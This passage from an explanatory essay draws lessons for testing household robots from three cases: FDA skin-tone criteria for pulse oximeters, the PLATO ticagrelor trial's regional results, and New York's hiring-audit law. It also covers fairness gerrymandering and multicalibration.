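The two gap criteria complement each other. Comparing bands is simple, but a band can contain quite different skin tones. The ITA criterion uses the whole range of skin tones and does not depend on where the FDA drew the band boundaries.

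The draft also makes it harder for makers to get a good result by choosing participants or readings. Makers should enrol available volunteers consecutively and exclude anyone whose data they used to calibrate the oximeter. That exclusion is the same precaution as testing a robot in homes that its engineers have not used for training. Everyone enrolled stays in the analysis, even if some of their readings are missing or invalid.

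### What floors and gaps each miss

The draft's gap criteria can catch problems that a floor would miss, and a floor can catch problems that they would miss. For an error such as Arms, a floor criterion is a maximum that no group may exceed. Three invented oximeters illustrate the difference. The example assumes that a quarter of the readings come from the darkest band, errors follow a bell curve that is the same at every saturation, and the study is large enough to make sampling error negligible. The last two rows give the probability of a reading above 94% when the true saturation is 92%.

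| | Oximeter P | Oximeter Q | Oximeter R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, two lighter bands | −0.75 | 0 | +2 |
| Bias, darkest band | +0.75 | 0 | +2 |
| Scatter, two lighter bands | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Scatter, darkest band | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Arms, everyone | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Arms, darkest band | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| FDA's three criteria | fails | passes | passes |
| Arms under 3% in every band | passes | fails | passes |
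| Low oxygen missed, lighter bands | 8% | 16% | 50% |
| Low oxygen missed, darkest band | 27% | 31% | 50% |

Oximeter P has the same Arms in every band, so a floor based on Arms would not reveal that it misses low oxygen three times as often in the darkest band. The gap criteria reject P because its bias differs by 1.5 points between bands. Oximeter Q passes the gap criteria because its bias is the same in every band, but a floor would reject it because its readings are twice as scattered in the darkest band.

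Oximeter R passes both kinds of test while missing half of low-oxygen cases in every band. It performs equally across skin tones, but it is too unreliable for deciding when to call a doctor. The FDA could address this with a different floor, requiring an oximeter to miss no more than, say, 20% of low-oxygen cases in any band, which would reject all three oximeters.

A limit on missed cases would also need a limit on false alarms. Otherwise, a maker could meet the limit on missed cases by making the oximeter read low for everyone. Martin and colleagues found that models that tended to read low missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms.

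### Is a gap of 1.5 points too wide?

Martin and colleagues criticise the draft for treating a difference of up to 1.5 points over 100° of ITA as acceptable at the saturations they studied. The largest difference among the five NHS models was about that size, and those models missed low oxygen much more often on dark skin. Martin and colleagues suggest that regulators may need stricter limits.

The draft is somewhat stricter than the 1.5-point limit suggests. The whole confidence interval must be below the limit, so an oximeter with a true difference of exactly 1.5 points would pass at most about one time in 40. The NHS study's 1.5-point shift was across 90° of ITA, the difference between typical light and typical dark skin. If the effect were proportional, the shift would be about 1.7 points across 100°, and that oximeter would probably fail.

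An oximeter with a shift of 0.8 points could still pass if the study were precise enough. If oximeter P's biases were −0.4 and +0.4 instead of −0.75 and +0.75, it would miss 12% of the low-oxygen cases in the lighter bands and 21% in the darkest. The criticism therefore seems right, although a lower limit alone would not deal with oximeters Q and R. The limit should depend on how many extra missed cases patients and doctors are willing to accept.

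The 3.5-point limit at lower saturations is even looser, but it may do less harm. If someone's true saturation is 80%, a reading 3.5 points too high is still 83.5%, which should cause alarm. An error of 1.5 points near 93% is more likely to change what somebody does.

### A smaller international test

ISO has revised its oximeter standard. The 2017 edition required only ten participants. Martin and colleagues report that it had no requirement for skin tone, while Pologe and colleagues report that it required at least two darkly pigmented participants. Either way, the test could reveal little about differences between groups.

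The 2025 draft of the revision raised the minimum to 24 participants, including at least six from the three darkest Monk shades and six from the lightest. That is clearly better than two in ten, but the groups are still far smaller than in the FDA's draft. The uncertainty about the difference between two bands would be about two and a half times as large with six people in each band as with 38, assuming the same variation between people. The smaller study would cost a maker less, but it would make it harder to prove that the difference was small.

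ISO published the final version of its standard, *Medical electrical equipment*, in April 2026. Its foreword lists changes including more participants with more varied skin tones, a lower maximum Arms and a required calculation of the difference in bias. British regulators expect oximeters to comply with the standard, although Martin and colleagues note that compliance is not mandatory.

### Makers move before the rule is final

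The FDA's proposal was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finalising it a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year. Even a final version would be a set of recommendations, and makers could propose another method that satisfies the law.

Some makers already test their oximeters across skin tones. Medtronic announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared an oximeter system whose clinical studies included the full range of skin tones. Its announcement also mentioned the new ISO standard. In July, Philips (2026) announced clearance for a sensor with an Arms of 1.6% and less than 0.5% difference in accuracy between light and dark skin at saturations of 85 to 100%.

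Philips's figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether the sensor would meet the draft's gap criteria. The difference between skin tones tends to be largest below 85%. If "accuracy" here means Arms, bias could also differ between skin tones without showing in the figure, as it does for oximeter P. A regulator's precise definitions let buyers compare such claims, even when the rule isn't binding.

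The FDA also proposes to let makers that demonstrate similar performance across skin tones say so on the package, and it would list their devices on its website. Makers of oximeters already on sale could submit new evidence to join the list, and the FDA would aim to review it within 30 days if only the labelling had changed. A hospital could then choose a listed device without waiting for the others to leave the market.

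### From fingertips to homes

A robot maker could copy several parts of this design. Many relevant features of a home, including doorway width, light and background noise, can be measured with instruments, as skin tone can. A tester can record them, recruit homes from the whole range and make sure enough of them are at the difficult end. Just as the darkest band must include people with very dark skin, a group of "small flats" should include some very small ones.

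Calculating how results change along a scale, as the FDA does with ITA, also works for some features of homes. Speech recognition, for example, may get steadily worse as noise increases. But a robot 60 cm wide may pass easily through every doorway wider than 65 cm and through none narrower than 60 cm. A straight line fitted to those results would be misleading, so the tester would need to find the width at which the robot starts to fail.

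Because melanin affects the oximeter's red light, testers know to compare the lightest and darkest skin at low saturation, and engineers can try a narrower light source. A robot's low success rate in one region is much less useful for deciding what to test or fix, because regions differ in many ways at once.

Household robots are also harder to test. Each oximeter reading is compared with an exact measurement from a blood sample, and one volunteer supplies about 20 of these comparisons. The FDA's 150 volunteers therefore provide at least 3,000 precise measurements of error, while Figure's 30 homes provided 420 passes or failures. An oximeter does essentially one task, but a robot may do dozens of chores, and the worst group may be different for each. Robots' software may also change more often. The FDA usually expects a new submission after a significant change to an oximeter's algorithm,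 and a comparable rule for robots could require repeating the home tests after each major update.

Even the oximeter test leaves out some difficult conditions. Its volunteers are healthy adults, and the FDA excludes people with uneven skin tone at the forehead or sensor. Makers can test low blood flow with a simulator instead of patients, although poor circulation can worsen the effect of dark skin. A robot test could have the same weakness if the maker tested dark rooms and cluttered rooms separately but never a room that was both.

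For oximeters intended for children under 12, the FDA suggests testing the sensor on adults with varied skin tones, then adding blood samples from children, which may not cover the full range of oxygen saturations. A robot maker could likewise test dangerous situations with child-sized dummies and observe real children only in safe ones. It would then have to explain why results with dummies predict how the robot will behave around a toddler.

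## A heart drug that seemed to fail in one region

Regulators also have to decide what to do when a product does well overall but badly in one place. The FDA faced this problem in 2010 with ticagrelor, an AstraZeneca drug that makes platelets less likely to form clots after a heart attack. In a trial in 43 countries, patients on ticagrelor did better overall than patients on an older drug, but those in the United States appeared to do worse.

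### Better overall, worse in the United States

The PLATO trial compared ticagrelor with clopidogrel, then a standard treatment. *Ticagrelor versus Clopidogrel in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 18,624 patients who had just been admitted to hospital with a heart attack or a related emergency. Each patient received one of the two drugs, chosen at random, for up to a year, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The main outcome was whether a patient died from vascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke.

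After 12 months, 9.8% of the ticagrelor patients had suffered one of these events, compared with 11.7% of the clopidogrel patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.92. A ratio below 1 favours ticagrelor. Deaths from any cause were also less common with ticagrelor, at 4.5% compared with 5.9%.

The American patients showed the opposite pattern, with events in 11.9% of those on ticagrelor and 9.5% of those on clopidogrel, according to *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program*. Brophy and Gelman's *Rethinking approaches to analysis of global randomised controlled trials* gives the US hazard ratio as 1.27, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.75. For North America, including Canada, the ratio was about 1.25. Outside the United States, ticagrelor reduced the risk by 19%, according to The Hospitalist's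 *Ticagrelor Okayed, But With High-Dose Aspirin Warning*.

The US interval includes 1, so the American results alone do not prove that ticagrelor was worse there. The evidence that its effect differed between the US and other countries is stronger. The current label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives a p-value of 0.009 for that comparison. If the drug worked equally well in both places, a difference this large would arise in fewer than one trial in 100.

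### How often chance produces a failing region

Apparent harm in one region is common even when a drug helps everyone equally. For example, it can happen in a trial with 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the expected benefit) whose patients are split equally among five regions.

1. At the usual significance level, 90% power requires a true benefit of 3.24 standard errors. Reaching significance takes 1.96, and doing so 90% of the time takes another 1.28.
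2. A region with a fifth of the patients has a standard error √5 times as large. The same benefit is therefore only 3.24/√5, or 1.45, of the region's own standard errors.
3. Random error cancels out a benefit of that size, and makes the drug look harmful, 7.4% of the time.
4. All five regions avoid this with a probability of 0.926⁵, or 68%. At least one region appears harmed in the other 32% of trials.

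The more regions there are, the more likely a false alarm becomes, as with the lowest score among Figure's 30 homes.

| Equal regions in a trial with 90% power | Chance that at least one appears harmed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 10 | 81% |

Mahaffey, Wojdyla and colleagues also arrived at 32% in *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region*, but for PLATO's own four regions. Those regions differed in size, and smaller ones give noisier results. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports only 1,814 patients from North America, which is just under a tenth of the total.

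This 32% is the chance of any reversal, however slight, and the American reversal was large. The width of the US interval implies a standard error of about 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. If the true US hazard ratio were 0.84, a result above 1 would occur about 14% of the time, but a result of 1.27 or more only about 0.6% of the time. The 0.6% makes the US result look more surprising than it was, because people singled out the United States after seeing the data and would have done the same with another country that had a bad result.

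Wallentin and colleagues had also looked for differences across 33 ways of dividing the patients and found three with p-values below 0.05: region, body weight and the use of lipid-lowering drugs. If none of the 33 made any real difference and the tests were independent, three or more would still reach that level about 23% of the time. However, the FDA notes that both cardiovascular deaths and non-fatal heart attacks showed the American pattern, which makes a real difference somewhat more believable. Chance remains a reasonable explanation, but 32% overstates how likely it was to produce this result.

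### The aspirin explanation

Nearly all patients in PLATO also took aspirin, and their doctors chose the dose. Mahaffey and colleagues found that 53.6% of American patients took a high dose, at least 300 mg a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. The FDA label describes a search through many other differences between American and foreign patients, including stent type and whether doctors planned an invasive procedure, but only aspirin dose appeared to affect the outcome.

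High-dose aspirin was associated with worse results for ticagrelor both inside and outside the United States. *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program* gives the hazard ratios for the United States, and a blog from NEJM, the journal that published PLATO, gives those for other countries.

| Daily aspirin | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mg or more | 1.62 (0.99–2.64) | 1.23 (0.71–2.14) |
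| 100 mg or less | 0.73 (0.40–1.33) | 0.78 (0.69–0.87) |

Americans on low-dose aspirin apparently benefited about as much as patients elsewhere. This is the best evidence for the aspirin explanation, because a general problem with American patients or hospitals should have affected this group too.

The evidence is still weak. Three of the four intervals include 1, and outside the United States chance would produce a difference between doses this large about 11% of the time. The researchers also found aspirin by searching for an explanation of the American result. The doses were not randomly assigned, and doctors could change them during the trial in response to a patient's condition, so patients on high and low doses may have differed in other ways. In *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), Lloyd Klein, a cardiology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says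 that no prospective trial had tested the hypothesis when the company offered it.

### Approval with a warning

AstraZeneca's first application failed. As Doshi recounts, outside advisers to the FDA voted 7–1 for approval in 2010 but urged the agency to require a further trial in American patients after the drug went on sale. The FDA had the legal power to require one, but instead it asked the company to reapply with a more detailed analysis of aspirin.

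Thomas Marciniak, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the second application, recommended rejecting it because he distrusted the trial's data and thought the American results might be the representative ones. A senior official overruled him, reasoning that the FDA should approve ticagrelor whether the American results came from chance or from aspirin.

The FDA approved ticagrelor in July 2011. The label carried a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, that taking more than 100 mg of aspirin a day makes the drug less effective, as NEJM's *Ticagrelor (Brilinta) Gains FDA Approval* (2011) reported. AstraZeneca also had to teach doctors about the risk, according to BioCentury's *Brilinta regulatory update* (2011).

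The official's reasoning is sound if chance and aspirin are the only possible explanations. If the result was due to chance, American patients benefit from ticagrelor anyway, and the warning does them little harm, since higher doses of aspirin have no established advantage for them. If aspirin caused the result, the warning removes the problem. But the warning would not help if ticagrelor worked less well in American patients for some other reason, or if the favourable results from elsewhere were wrong.

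In March 2024 the FDA approved removing the boxed warning about aspirin. Its reason, given in the *Supplement Approval*, was that the label already stated the right aspirin dose for each use. The May 2026 label still advises doctors to avoid higher aspirin doses and describes a "strong suggestion" that they reduce the drug's effectiveness.

### Doubts about the other regions

Doshi's investigation raises the possibility that the American results were more accurate. AstraZeneca monitored the trial sites itself in most countries. In the four countries where only outside organisations did so (Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States), ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel. It did much better in Hungary and Poland, where the company monitored the sites.

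Critics noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it has the same weakness as the aspirin explanation. PLATO's leaders maintain that there is no reason to suspect that the choice of monitor affected the outcome. The US Justice Department investigated the trial and closed the case in 2014, later telling Doshi that the allegations lacked sufficient merit. But Doshi found that the statistical paper offered in the trial's defence did not directly compare the sites AstraZeneca monitored with those it did not. Its lead author, Kevin Carroll, had been the company's chief statistician and also co-wrote Mahaffey and colleagues' analysis of chance and aspirin.

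Later trials have not settled the question. In one with mostly Japanese patients, 9.0% of those on ticagrelor had a main event, compared with 6.3% of those on clopidogrel, but *Clopidogrel Versus Prasugrel Versus Ticagrelor in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndrome* notes that the trial was too small to establish a difference. A Canadian trial found similar results for the two drugs, but it took place at a single centre. It was also not an independent check on PLATO's North American results, because its main analysis used them as a starting point. Some cardiologists think better stents and preventive treatment have reduced how much ticagrelor can help.

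Using a model that partly pools information across regions, Brophy and Gelman estimate an average hazard ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.10. The interval is wide enough that they consider the benefit unconfirmed, especially for Americans. By June 2025, 14 years after the approval, nobody had run the second American trial that the advisers wanted.

### Rules for regional consistency

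Japan's health ministry had published rules for such comparisons in 2007, while PLATO was still recruiting. It wanted global trials to include enough Japanese patients to show whether the overall result applied to them, and it offered two methods for choosing the number:

- **Keep half of the effect.** The effect in Japan should have at least an 80% chance of being half the overall effect or more, assuming that the drug works equally well everywhere.
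- **Same direction everywhere.** There should be at least an 80% chance that every region's result favours the drug.

Under the first method, a trial with 90% power needs a Japanese share of about 1/(0.75 + (0.5 × 3.24/0.84)²), or 22%. Here 3.24 is the expected benefit in standard errors, as before, and 0.84 is the number of standard errors for an 80% chance. If PLATO's designers had applied this rule to North America, they would have needed about 4,200 patients there instead of 1,814. With 1,814, a drug that worked equally well everywhere would have shown less than half its overall effect in North America about 30% of the time.

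Five regions cannot each supply 22% of the patients, so a trial that has to meet this requirement in all of them needs more patients. The table compares the total number of patients under several rules, assuming five equal regions and a drug that works equally well in all of them.

| Requirement | Patients relative to an ordinary trial |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of a significant benefit overall | 1.0 |
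| 80% chance for any given region to keep half of the effect | 1.15 |
| 80% chance that all five regions favour the drug | 1.4 |
| 80% chance that all five regions keep half of the effect | 4.9 |
| 90% chance for any given region to prove the benefit by itself | 5.0 |

Looking for agreement in direction is therefore fairly cheap, while proof in every region costs as much as five separate trials.

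In 2017 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted a guideline called E17 for trials that span several regions. Under E17, a trial is not expected to prove the benefit separately in each region. The guideline recommends a compromise between enrolling the same number of patients in every region and enrolling in proportion to how many patients each region has. It also lets designers pool regions, or similar patients from different regions, if they expect the drug to work similarly across the pool. Designers have to choose the pools before the trial and justify them by factors such as genetics, diet or medical practice.

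Pooling countries reduces the number of patients a trial needs, because two countries with 11% each can together supply the 22%. Pooling can also produce better groups than geography does. If PLATO's designers had suspected in advance that aspirin dose mattered, they could have grouped Americans on low doses with similar patients abroad. But pooling can hide a failure in the smaller country, so a shared border is not a good enough reason to pool two countries.

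When one region's result differs, E17 advises checking whether the difference is biologically plausible, whether related outcomes show it too, and whether other trials confirm it. Some regulators also want more local data from the start. According to *Variation in Patient Profiles and Outcomes in US and Non-US Subgroups*, the FDA increasingly asks that major trials include a certain proportion of American patients.

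### When a robot fails in one region

A robot maker should be slower than a drug regulator to blame chance for a poor result in one group. Most drugs affect people in broadly similar ways, but homes differ a great deal, and DeVries and colleagues found differences of about 15 percentage points between countries in object recognition alone. Delaying a robot also does less harm than delaying a drug. If PLATO's overall result applied to Americans, a delay in approval would have meant about 14 extra deaths in the first year for every 1,000 patients who went without ticagrelor. A household that waits three months for a laundry robot has to keep folding its laundry by hand.

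If a region narrowly misses the threshold and nobody was in danger, the natural first step is to test again. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 94% in all five regions, and the maker requires at least 90 successes in 100 independent runs in each. There is about a 17% chance that at least one region will fail. In a second test of 100 runs in new homes, that region would pass 96% of the time. A region with a true rate of 85% would pass only 10% of the time, so one retest separates the two cases fairly well. But if the maker allowed three retests and counted the best, the 85% region would pass 27% of the time, so the maker should set the number of retests beforehand.

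A second failure is reason to look for the cause, and so is a first failure that is large or shows up in several chores at once. A robot maker can assign the suspected cause at random, which PLATO's researchers did not do. If engineers suspect dim kitchens, they can fit brighter lamps for a random half of the runs in the failing region, and dim the lights for half of the runs in a region where the robot does well. The success rate should rise in the brightened runs and fall in the dimmed ones. If it doesn't, lighting is not the main problem, even if it seemed to explain the original results.

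Explaining the failure correctly does not fix it. A label telling customers to buy brighter lamps, like the aspirin warning, would help only those who followed it. Before selling the robot in that region, the maker should test it there in homes where residents have received only that instruction.

Until the robot passes such a test, the maker should keep it out of that region. Possible injuries justify keeping it out immediately, even if chance could explain them. The FDA's advisers proposed a looser condition for ticagrelor, allowing sales to start while a new trial ran. That made sense for a drug that might save lives, but a robot maker can finish its retest before the first local sale.

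The danger of explaining away a real failure is greatest when the maker interprets the results. Any region differs from the others in dozens of ways, and engineers who want to release on time will find one that fits the failure. Writing down what the explanation predicts before the next test makes it harder to excuse a real failure. Using the same outside testers in every region also helps. If outsiders test only one region and the robot fails only there, the maker may need to repeat the tests in the regions where it passed.

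## How group boundaries can hide failures: New York's hiring audits

A robot maker that could draw its groups so that none of them failed would never have to explain a failing region. New York City's experience with hiring software shows why the rules for groups and data matter. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires separate tests by sex and race for software that screens job applicants or employees up for promotion.

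### What the law requires

An employer may use a screening tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the formulas. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor first calculates a selection rate for each category, meaning the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The main result is the impact ratio:

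impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median.

Auditors calculate the ratio for two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of the two. One of DCWP's invented examples shows why the combinations matter. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", with these results among others:

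| Category | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Asian applicants | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

The ratios for women and for Asian applicants both understate how badly Asian women do, although 12 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no particular action whatever the audit finds, according to DCWP's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). New York therefore requires disaggregated evaluation but sets no release threshold. A low ratio can still expose an employer to legal claims, because a state law signed in December 2025 expressly recognises claims over discriminatory effects, even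 unintended ones, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains. This gives employers a reason to prefer data that produce good ratios.

The four-fifths rule would be too lenient for household robots. A robot that succeeds in 95% of runs in large homes and 76% in small ones would pass, because the ratio of the two rates is exactly 0.8, but it would fail nearly five times as often in the small homes.

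### Leaving out groups under 2%

An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must justify the omission and also give the category's size and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio.

There is a statistical case for this clause. In another of DCWP's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

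But a percentage is the wrong measure of whether a group is too small. Among the 168 applicants in the example, 2% is about three people, so the auditor must calculate ratios for groups as small as four. Among a million applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 19,000. A robot maker should instead set a minimum number of runs per group and test more wherever a group falls short. Unlike an employer, which cannot produce more Native American applicants for an audit, a robot maker can rent more homes of a rare type.

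### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so none would have appeared if the law had required results only by sex. Some of the low ratios could be due to chance, since a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

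Auditors also frequently used the 2% clause to omit ratios for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each category's ratio could go if all the unidentified applicants belonged to that category and the tool had selected none of them. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the unidentified applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure would be 28%.

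Unlabelled test runs would cause the same problem for a robot. Suppose a robot completes 36 of 40 runs with users over 75, a rate of 90%. In another 15 runs, six of which failed, the testers forgot to record the user's age. If all six failures involved users over 75 and none of the successes did, the true rate is 36 of 46, or 78%. A maker with an 80% floor should repeat those 15 runs before claiming to have met the floor.

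The choice of data was another weakness. When an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor may use test data, and DCWP set no requirements for that data. Some audits used randomly generated scores, which provide no information about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the audit.

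A correctly calculated impact ratio can still measure the wrong outcome. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 16 men and four women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25. Similarly, a household robot could perform equally well in every group when handling one towel but very unequally when handling a full basket.

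### An enforcer that found one problem in 32 companies

Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Wright and others, whom Gerchick and colleagues cite, call this situation "null compliance".

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt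 in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that carries out hiring audits.

DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the law. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025) also reports that there were few complaints, which is less reassuring given the misdirected calls. DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond those that people report. That may change, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities.

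### Fairness gerrymandering

Even an honest, well-enforced test can miss a failure if it examines one trait at a time. Suppose a robot maker sorts homes by size and by type of floor, and all four combinations are equally common. The success rates are:

| | Carpet | Hard floor | Both floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small homes | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Large homes | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Both sizes | 85% | 85% | 85% |

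If the required success rate is at least 80% in each group, the robot passes in small homes, large homes, carpeted homes and hard-floored homes. Yet half of all customers live in homes where it succeeds only 75% of the time.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

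A maker could produce the robot in the table by accident if it collected its training data mostly in small carpeted flats and large hard-floored houses. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common techniques for making models fair often satisfy the limits for single traits but break them for combinations of traits.

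Testing all four combinations would reveal this robot's failures, but a third trait can hide them again. Suppose the table applies only in bright homes, and the 95% and 75% figures are swapped in dim ones. Every combination of two traits, such as small and carpeted or small and dim, now averages 85%. Only testing all eight three-trait combinations would reveal the failures. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but partial cancellation is enough to lift a weak group above a threshold.

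### Other ways to make a weak group disappear

A maker can merge a weak region with a strong one. If the robot succeeds in 72% of runs in one region and 92% in the other, the merged region reaches 80% once the strong region supplies 40% of the runs. After merging them, the maker could reach that share just by testing more in the strong region. Weighting each region's success rate by its share of customers would prevent this, but the two regions would still be merged.

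If the rules let a maker ignore small groups, it can split a group its robots serve poorly into pieces small enough to ignore. Under a 2% clause, a maker could not omit a group with 6% of customers, but it could omit those same customers after dividing them into four groups of 1.5% each. New York's employers cannot do this because the categories come from a federal reporting form.

Choosing groups after seeing the results is harder to detect because each choice can look reasonable by itself. Suppose six regions have equal numbers of customers and success rates of 95, 93, 91, 85, 74 and 70%. The maker wants to report them as three pairs and has promised at least 80% in each. Six of the 15 possible pairings meet that promise. For example, the maker could join the 70% region to the 95% one and the 74% region to the 93% one, then justify the result by climate or building style. Gerchick and colleagues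 cite warnings about a similar practice in hiring audits called "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that give the best figures.

A maker can also leave difficult homes out of the test. Suppose a robot is tested 100 times in small flats. It succeeds in 90% of the 80 runs in ordinary flats, but in only 30% of the 20 runs in flats with very narrow hallways. Its overall success rate is 78%, just below the threshold, but excluding the flats with narrow hallways raises it to 90%. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's law similarly lets auditors exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it. A robot maker that leaves such flats out of its test should also leave them out of the operational design domain.

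### The modifiable areal unit problem

Geographers have long known that statistics for areas depend on where the boundaries are. They call this the modifiable areal unit problem. The scale effect comes from changing the size of the areas, and the zoning effect comes from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of areas the same.

The six regions show both the scale effect and the zoning effect. The scale effect is the drop in the lowest reported success rate from 84.7%, when all six regions form one group, to 70%, when each is reported separately. The zoning effect is the change in the lowest rate when the maker joins the regions into three pairs, which can range from 72% to 82.5% depending on which regions are joined. The robot's performance in each home is the same under every grouping.

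No way of grouping homes is right for every purpose, and a robot can pass when homes are grouped by country but fail when they are grouped by income. A maker that can withhold its robot from one country but not from one district, for example, has a good reason to test by country, though it should also look for variation within each country.

### Letting an outside body fix the groups

The most direct remedy is for a regulator or standards body to define the groups before anyone runs a test. New York's law does this, which is its best feature, so no employer can merge Asian women with white women to improve a ratio.

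A fixed list of groups protects only the groups on it. Local Law 144 omits age, disability and pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes this partly to industry lobbying. Nearly every audit covered only the required categories. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also identify demographic inclusiveness as one of the law's critical challenges. An official list for household robots might include floor type and region but omit glass tables, which could matter more.

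A fixed list also leaves many other choices open. The impact ratio has a set definition, but its results were still inconsistent. It compares every category with the most selected one, so no ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. An outside body would therefore also have to fix the choice of homes, the number of runs and the treatment of missing labels. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep every audit on a public website. A robot maker could similarly register its groups and test plan before the first run, which would make later changes visible.

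### Checking many overlapping groups

A tester can check many ways of grouping homes at once instead of choosing one. A small carpeted flat then counts in the results for small homes, for carpeted homes and for small carpeted homes.

Multicalibration, which Kearns and colleagues credit to Hébert-Johnson and others, applies this idea to predictions. Suppose a robot estimates its probability of success before each chore. Its estimates are calibrated if it completes about 90% of the chores it gives a 90% chance, about 70% of those it gives a 70% chance, and so on. Multicalibration requires the estimates to be approximately calibrated within every group on a long list, including groups that overlap.

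The robot in the table could predict 85% in every home. Its predictions would then be calibrated overall and for each single trait, but 10 points off in all four combinations. An algorithm can correct this step by step:

1. Look for a group on the list where the predictions are too high or too low by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Adjust the predictions in that group.
3. Repeat until no group on the list exceeds the tolerance.

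If the list includes combinations of size and floor, the predictions end up near 95% and 75%. The robot could then warn an owner before starting a chore it will probably spoil.

However, multicalibration improves the predictions without changing the robot's performance. A robot that succeeds 60% of the time everywhere and predicts 60% satisfies it. The maker would still need a floor criterion, and the method would miss a weak group that is not on the list.

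### Why searching every subgroup is hard

An automatic search looks for weak groups that nobody has listed, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of traits. A group can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no trait, such as carpet, stairs or pets, so 20 traits give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. A computer that checks a million groups a second would need about an hour for 20 traits and roughly 385,000 years for 40.

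Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally equivalent to agnostic learning, a known hard problem. Agnostic learning means finding a good simple rule for predicting an outcome when no rule predicts it perfectly. A huge number of possible subgroups would not by itself make the search hard, because a clever method might skip most of them.

Testers can label each test run a success or a failure, then look for a rule that predicts failures from the traits of the home. If "small and hard-floored" predicts failures better than guessing does, homes with those traits are a weak group. A method that could always find weak groups quickly could therefore also learn such rules quickly. Computer scientists have good reason to think no such method exists, even for rules that only join traits with "and".

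An obvious shortcut fails for the four kinds of home. A program could search for the single trait with the lowest success rate, then divide those homes further, but every trait has a rate of 85%, so none stands out and the search stops. An ordinary linear regression on size and floor type would also show no effect of either.

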